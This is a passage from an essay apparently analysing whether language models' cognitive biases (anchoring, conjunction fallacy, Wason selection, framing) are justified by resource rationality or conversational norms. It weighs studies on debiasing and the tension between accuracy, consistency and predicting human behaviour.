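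The same reasoning can produce an anchoring effect. People asked when George Washington was first elected president may start from 1776, which they know as the year the colonies declared independence, and adjust upwards. A typical answer is 1786.5, while the correct year is 1789. Suppose that each step of adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and that a step is worth the effort only if it brings the estimate at least half a year closer. The first step gains 2.6 years, the eighth 0.55 and the ninth 0.44, so it is best to stop after eight, with the estimate about two years too low. If a step took a tenth of the effort, it would be worth taking 18, and the error would shrink to about three months. These figures are invented, but they show that if this defence of anchoring is right, the bias should shrink as thinking takes less effort.

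Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a method for building models of the mind, not as a new standard for judging people's answers. They also think it is too early to say how close people come to the ideal. In some simple perceptual tasks, people gather more information than the best trade-off would justify.

### Which excuses does a machine have?

Lieder and Griffiths build on bounded optimality, an idea computer scientists originally developed for artificial agents. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would perform better on the same hardware. So the theory applies to machines, but the standard depends on each machine's own limits. A rule of thumb that suits a brain with a small working memory won't necessarily suit a network that can process thousands of words at once.

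Limited time is a weak justification for anchoring in a model that can use plenty of tokens. In Kraishan's experiment, anchoring was as strong after the longest reasoning as after none, whereas the resource-rational account predicts that it should weaken if extra tokens lead to more adjustment. They may not, since a model can use them to discuss the market for its product without ever revisiting the anchor. But in that case the model anchors because it uses its available resources badly, which is a fault even by this more forgiving standard.

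Another human habit is similarly hard to justify in a language model. When one of two options is right 70% of the time and the other is right the remaining 30%, people tend to choose each about as often as it is right. This makes them right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), whereas always choosing the better option would make them right 70% of the time. Lieder and Griffiths cite an explanation in which people run only a few mental simulations for each decision. Someone who simulated the outcome once and chose accordingly would match the frequencies exactly. But a language model giving a one-word answer can pick the most likely token with no more computation than sampling takes.

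Whether scarce data justifies a model's biases depends on the question. A model is trained on far more text about used cars than any buyer has read, but it may have as little information as anyone about one company's customers.

Of the excuses made for human errors, those based on conversation apply best to models. A model trained on human text has learned that speakers usually mention things for a reason, so it too might take "probable" to mean "plausible". Researchers can check this by asking for frequencies, as Hertwig and Gigerenzer did with people. If the model still estimates that a group of 200 women includes more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers, the ambiguity of "probable" can't explain the error.

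The original Linda problem is a poor test of this because models have encountered it so often. *What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023) describes an informal trial in which ChatGPT solved a version about Marta, aged 33, and then explained the fallacy correctly. The paper leaves open whether ChatGPT had reasoned or had imitated people who knew the answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used an easier version, in which the description states that Linda is active in the feminist movement and the options are "bank teller" and "active in the feminist movement". The second option is certain, so the question requires no probability theory. Yet the paper cites o1's answer as an example of how memory of the famous puzzle can contaminate a model's reasoning about an easier one.

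In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight recent models on probability exercises, where the standard for a correct answer isn't in dispute. The models averaged 96% on standard exercises and 59% on ones designed to trigger a mistaken intuition. Their performance fell by more than 20% when the researchers disguised a problem's familiar wording, and by up to 34% when the prompt included a misleading suggestion. On questions like these, a model that was less biased in this sense would be right more often.

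The opposite mistake is to treat every difference from human reasoning as a defect. Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warns against dismissing a model's strategy because people would use another, and against overlooking incidental obstacles that keep a model from showing an ability it has. The negative loss aversion scores in Kraishan's experiment may reflect a different strategy rather than a defect, since an agent maximising expected winnings would also get them.

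### Cautious optimism

The philosopher David Thorstad defends models with arguments that others have used to defend people. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Thorstad (2024) is optimistic about many alleged biases but willing to accept those supported by good evidence. In his full paper, *Cognitive bias in large language models*, he counts a model's answer as biased if the same answer from a person would be biased, and argues that three reported biases fail this test.

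The first case is Wason's four-card puzzle, in which people tend to check the vowel and the even number, although the even number can't break the rule. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that people are instead asking whether two things go together, and assume both are fairly rare. An example is the rule that everyone who eats a certain mushroom falls ill. In the invented figures below, 10% of people ate it and 20% are ill. The last column gives the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, for someone who initially thinks the rule is as likely to be true as false.

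| Whom to check | Result if the rule holds | Result if illness is unrelated | Information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone who ate it | 100% are ill | 20% are ill | 0.61 |
| Someone who is ill | 50% ate it | 10% ate it | 0.15 |
| Someone who is well | 0% ate it | 10% ate it | 0.05 |
| Someone who didn't eat it | 11% are ill | 20% are ill | 0.01 |

The two most informative checks correspond to the cards that people usually choose. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that Dasgupta and colleagues tested in 2022, also tended to choose the supposedly wrong card, and Thorstad argues that the same defence should apply to it.

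This reading suits everyday claims about mushrooms better than a puzzle about finding out whether a rule is true of four cards on a table. It also addresses a different question from belief-bias experiments, which ask people to judge validity regardless of truth. Thorstad points out that Chinchilla moved much closer to the logical answers after five rounds of practice. This suggests that it could reason logically but hadn't been answering the question it was given.

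His second case is stronger. Lin and Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories, one of which, "no interaction", covered 85.2% of the examples. They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and counted any departure from an even 20% per category as availability bias. But a model with no information about a pair should fall back on how common each category is. The 20% norm is also arbitrary, because merging the four kinds of interaction into one would change it to 50%.

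After training on all 25,296 examples, GPT-3 exceeded the 20% norm for "no interaction" by 52 points, so it chose that category 72% of the time. Thorstad reads this as too little reliance on background frequencies, if anything. The results from smaller training sets fit his account less well. The same calculation gives 98% with 100 examples, well above the true share, and 60% with 1,000. Although the researchers' 20% norm was wrong, the model didn't closely follow the true frequencies either.

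In the third case, Jones and Steinhardt placed tempting but wrong code before a programming problem, and two code-writing models copied parts of it. Thorstad replies that the wrong code closely resembled a correct solution, and that the models had learned from prompts whose writers were mostly trying to help. To prove anchoring bias, researchers would have to show that a model gave the code more weight than it deserved.

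That defence works only if the cue might be informative, so it doesn't cover Gemma-2-2b, which often followed suggestions even from users who said they were almost certainly wrong. Thorstad doesn't claim that his strategies excuse everything. In his 2024 summary, he accepts evidence that models choose differently between two programmes against a disease depending on whether the prompt gives the number of people saved or the number who die, and he considers this effect undesirable.

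His paper also discusses Dasgupta and colleagues' argument that an apparent bias shared by very different kinds of mind may be a sensible response to the problem, because such minds are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. But language models learned from human text, so we should expect them to share human biases whether or not those biases are sensible. The argument would be stronger for a system that had never learned from people.

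### Choosing which biases to keep

In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question the whole project of debiasing. They say it assumes that cognitive biases do nothing useful and that removing them leaves a neutral decision maker, and they reject both assumptions.

Their argument against the first is that biases often help people reach satisfactory decisions. A doctor may describe a treatment by its survival rate because it compares well with the alternatives, and this gives the patient a basis for deciding. Wording can carry such information, and a patient who responds to it isn't being irrational. But this defence depends on a doctor having chosen the words. If two users describe identical treatments to a chatbot and get opposite advice because one typed "90% survive" and the other "10% die", the difference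 in wording reflects nothing about the treatment. To justify the opposite advice, one would have to show that each user's wording tracked what was best for that user.

Some evidence suggests that debiasing can damage useful habits. When Huang and colleagues told models to ignore bias, accuracy on questions about framing rose from 17.7% to 24.3%. But accuracy fell from 42.8% to 21.8% on hyperbolic discounting (giving too much weight to immediate rewards) and from 57.9% to 44.6% on the halo effect (letting one good quality influence the judgement of others). They suggest that the instructions interfered with valid heuristics. The instructions may also just have made the models' answers more erratic.

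The objection that removing a bias doesn't make a model neutral is more convincing. Dentella and colleagues imagine a self-driving car heading for three pedestrians that could turn and hit one instead. A car with an omission bias, which favours inaction, carries straight on. A car without it turns because somebody has decided that it should count deaths and ignore the difference between causing and allowing them. Developers who remove the bias have to replace it with some moral view.

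They extend this point to all cognitive biases, including the habit of answering "no" whatever the question, but it is much weaker there. Developers still have to decide which answer a model should give, yet no culture or moral theory needs the contradictory advice that this habit produces. Correcting a probability error on a clearly worded question doesn't require a choice of values either.

Dentella and colleagues write that developers could either try to remove all human-like biases, taking logic as the ideal, or keep the biases that work well in practice. The second option would require them to decide what counts as working well and for whom, since a bias that helps one age group or culture may not help another. The article shows that a lower bias score isn't enough to prove that a model decides better. But it is a commentary without experiments, so it doesn't show that any particular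 biased model decides better than a less biased one.

### Correct, consistent or human

Being correct and being consistent are different aims. Suppose one forecaster knows more about the weather than another, but gives rain a probability of 90% and no rain 20%, which is inconsistent because the two add up to 110%. The other consistently gives 50% to each. If it rains, the first forecaster's squared errors add up to 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 and the second's to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so the inconsistent forecaster is much more accurate.

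But she could have done better still by subtracting half the excess from each figure, giving 85% and 15%. The total would then fall to 0.045 if it rains, and from 1.450 to 1.445 if it stays dry. In general, if the two probabilities add up to 1 + *e*, this correction lowers the total by *e*²/2 whatever the weather does. Making a model consistent is therefore worthwhile if nothing else gets worse, but not if it means moving the model to 50% every time. Thorstad adds that developers may have to trade freedom from bias against speed, effort and resilience, and recommends testing models in the settings where people will use them.

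Predicting people is a third aim, and it can conflict with both of the others. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call language models arguably the most predictive models of human cognition available, and developers trained Centaur specifically to predict people. If 85% of people choose the feminist bank teller, a model standing in for survey respondents should choose her 85% of the time, but a model giving advice should never choose her when the question is clearly worded. A compromise model that made the error in 42.5% of its answers would still often give wrong advice, and it would reproduce only half the human error rate.

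Researchers who simulate people therefore check that the biases are present. For this purpose, a simulated doctor who never showed anchoring bias would be a failure. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) describes simulated decision makers for clinical choices, some prompted to behave as people do and others to behave rationally. The human-like ones generally showed more signs of bias, and the gap between the groups was wider when the wording invited a bias. The check is rough, because the results matched theory imperfectly and other language models did the labelling.

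Representing people is harder than predicting them. A model that votes or negotiates on someone's behalf should share that person's goals, but it is less clear that it should share their mistakes. If a person would support a policy when told how many lives it saves but oppose it when told how many people die, the model has no single preference to follow. Its developers would have to decide whether it should act on the person's immediate answer or the one they would give after seeing both descriptions.

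An adviser can also use knowledge about human error without sharing the error. If it can predict that a patient will react differently to "90 in 100 survive" and "10 in 100 die", it can give the patient both figures and make the same recommendation under either wording.
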